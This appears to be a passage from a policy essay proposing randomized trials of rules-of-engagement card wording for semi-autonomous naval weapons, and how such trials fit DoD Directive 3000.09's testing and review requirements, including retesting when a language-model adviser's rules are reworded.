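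Mistakes in a simulation also kill no one, so the test needs another way to hold operators accountable. It would be better to have each operator explain two of her decisions, picked at random, to a senior officer afterwards than to fine participants for mistakes. The explanations would create some accountability without indicating where the threshold lies. Fines of, say, nine points for a false engagement and one for a missed engagement would imply a 90 per cent threshold under the threshold formula, whatever rule is on the card. Participants who cared about the money would then follow the fines and ignore the wording.

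Laboratory experiments can't reproduce the fear of being hit, but researchers can vary the pressure, for instance by cutting the time from 15 seconds to 8 or adding more contacts. If the gap between the cards widens as the pressure rises, the laboratory figure is probably too low for combat. Navies could also study their records. Crews rarely fire at aircraft, but they often issue warnings or ask for permission to fire. A navy that introduced a new card on some ships before others could compare these actions across the two groups.

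Secrecy need not prevent testing. The full text of a current rule may be classified, but many of its phrases, such as "reasonable certainty" and "weapons tight", are public. Even the new targeting doctrine is unclassified, according to NDTV, although the Pentagon has not released it. Outside researchers can test the public phrases. Military researchers with the right clearances can then repeat the trial with the real text and publish only the difference between the two groups, which reveals neither the rule nor how often crews fire. A service may still withhold a result it dislikes, but registering the design publicly beforehand would at least let outsiders ask what happened.

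### Fitting the trial into Directive 3000.09

Much of what such a trial needs already exists. The Department of Defense requires realistic developmental and operational testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however they were procured. This includes the battery on the warship, although it is exempt from senior approval. A service that already has crews, consoles and simulated contacts for an operational test could give half the crews a card with different wording at little extra cost.

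The trial would also help test the interface. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) called for an interface that trained operators could readily understand. The 2023 edition adds an example of how to achieve this, by "clearly indicating what actions operators need to perform" and which ones the system will perform. The question about what happens if the operator presses neither key tests whether the interface makes this clear. If 60 trained operators answer it and all of them are right, the share of such operators who would get it wrong is probably below 5 per cent. If 10 of the 60 are wrong, the screen or the card needs work before the certainty phrases are debated.

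The senior review before fielding requires a demonstration that operators can exercise appropriate judgment. A lenient official might accept a single case of a good operator overriding a wrong tag. The trial would measure how often ordinary operators override wrong tags, and whether that rate depends on their card. Officials would still have to decide what rate is high enough, because the directive doesn't set one.

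After the initial operational tests, the directive calls for new testing when the system is changed, to check that critical safety features still work. It doesn't list a reworded card or a new rule of engagement among the changes that require this. The nearest provisions are periodic reviews of training and doctrine, and monitoring for changes in the system's design or environment. A new phrase that moved a battery's operators from 80 to 90 per cent certainty might therefore not lead to new testing, even though a small software patch could.

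If the battery's adviser is a language model with the rules in its instructions, rewording a rule changes what the software does, so there is a good case for treating the rewording as a change to the system. The 2023 directive doesn't address this. The drafters of the next edition could add a sentence on it, but they are under pressure to speed things up. In his letter about the revision, Gallego asked what would reduce the risks if the new text compressed testing and evaluation. Testers with a shorter schedule would probably drop the comparison of two cards early, since no rule requires it.
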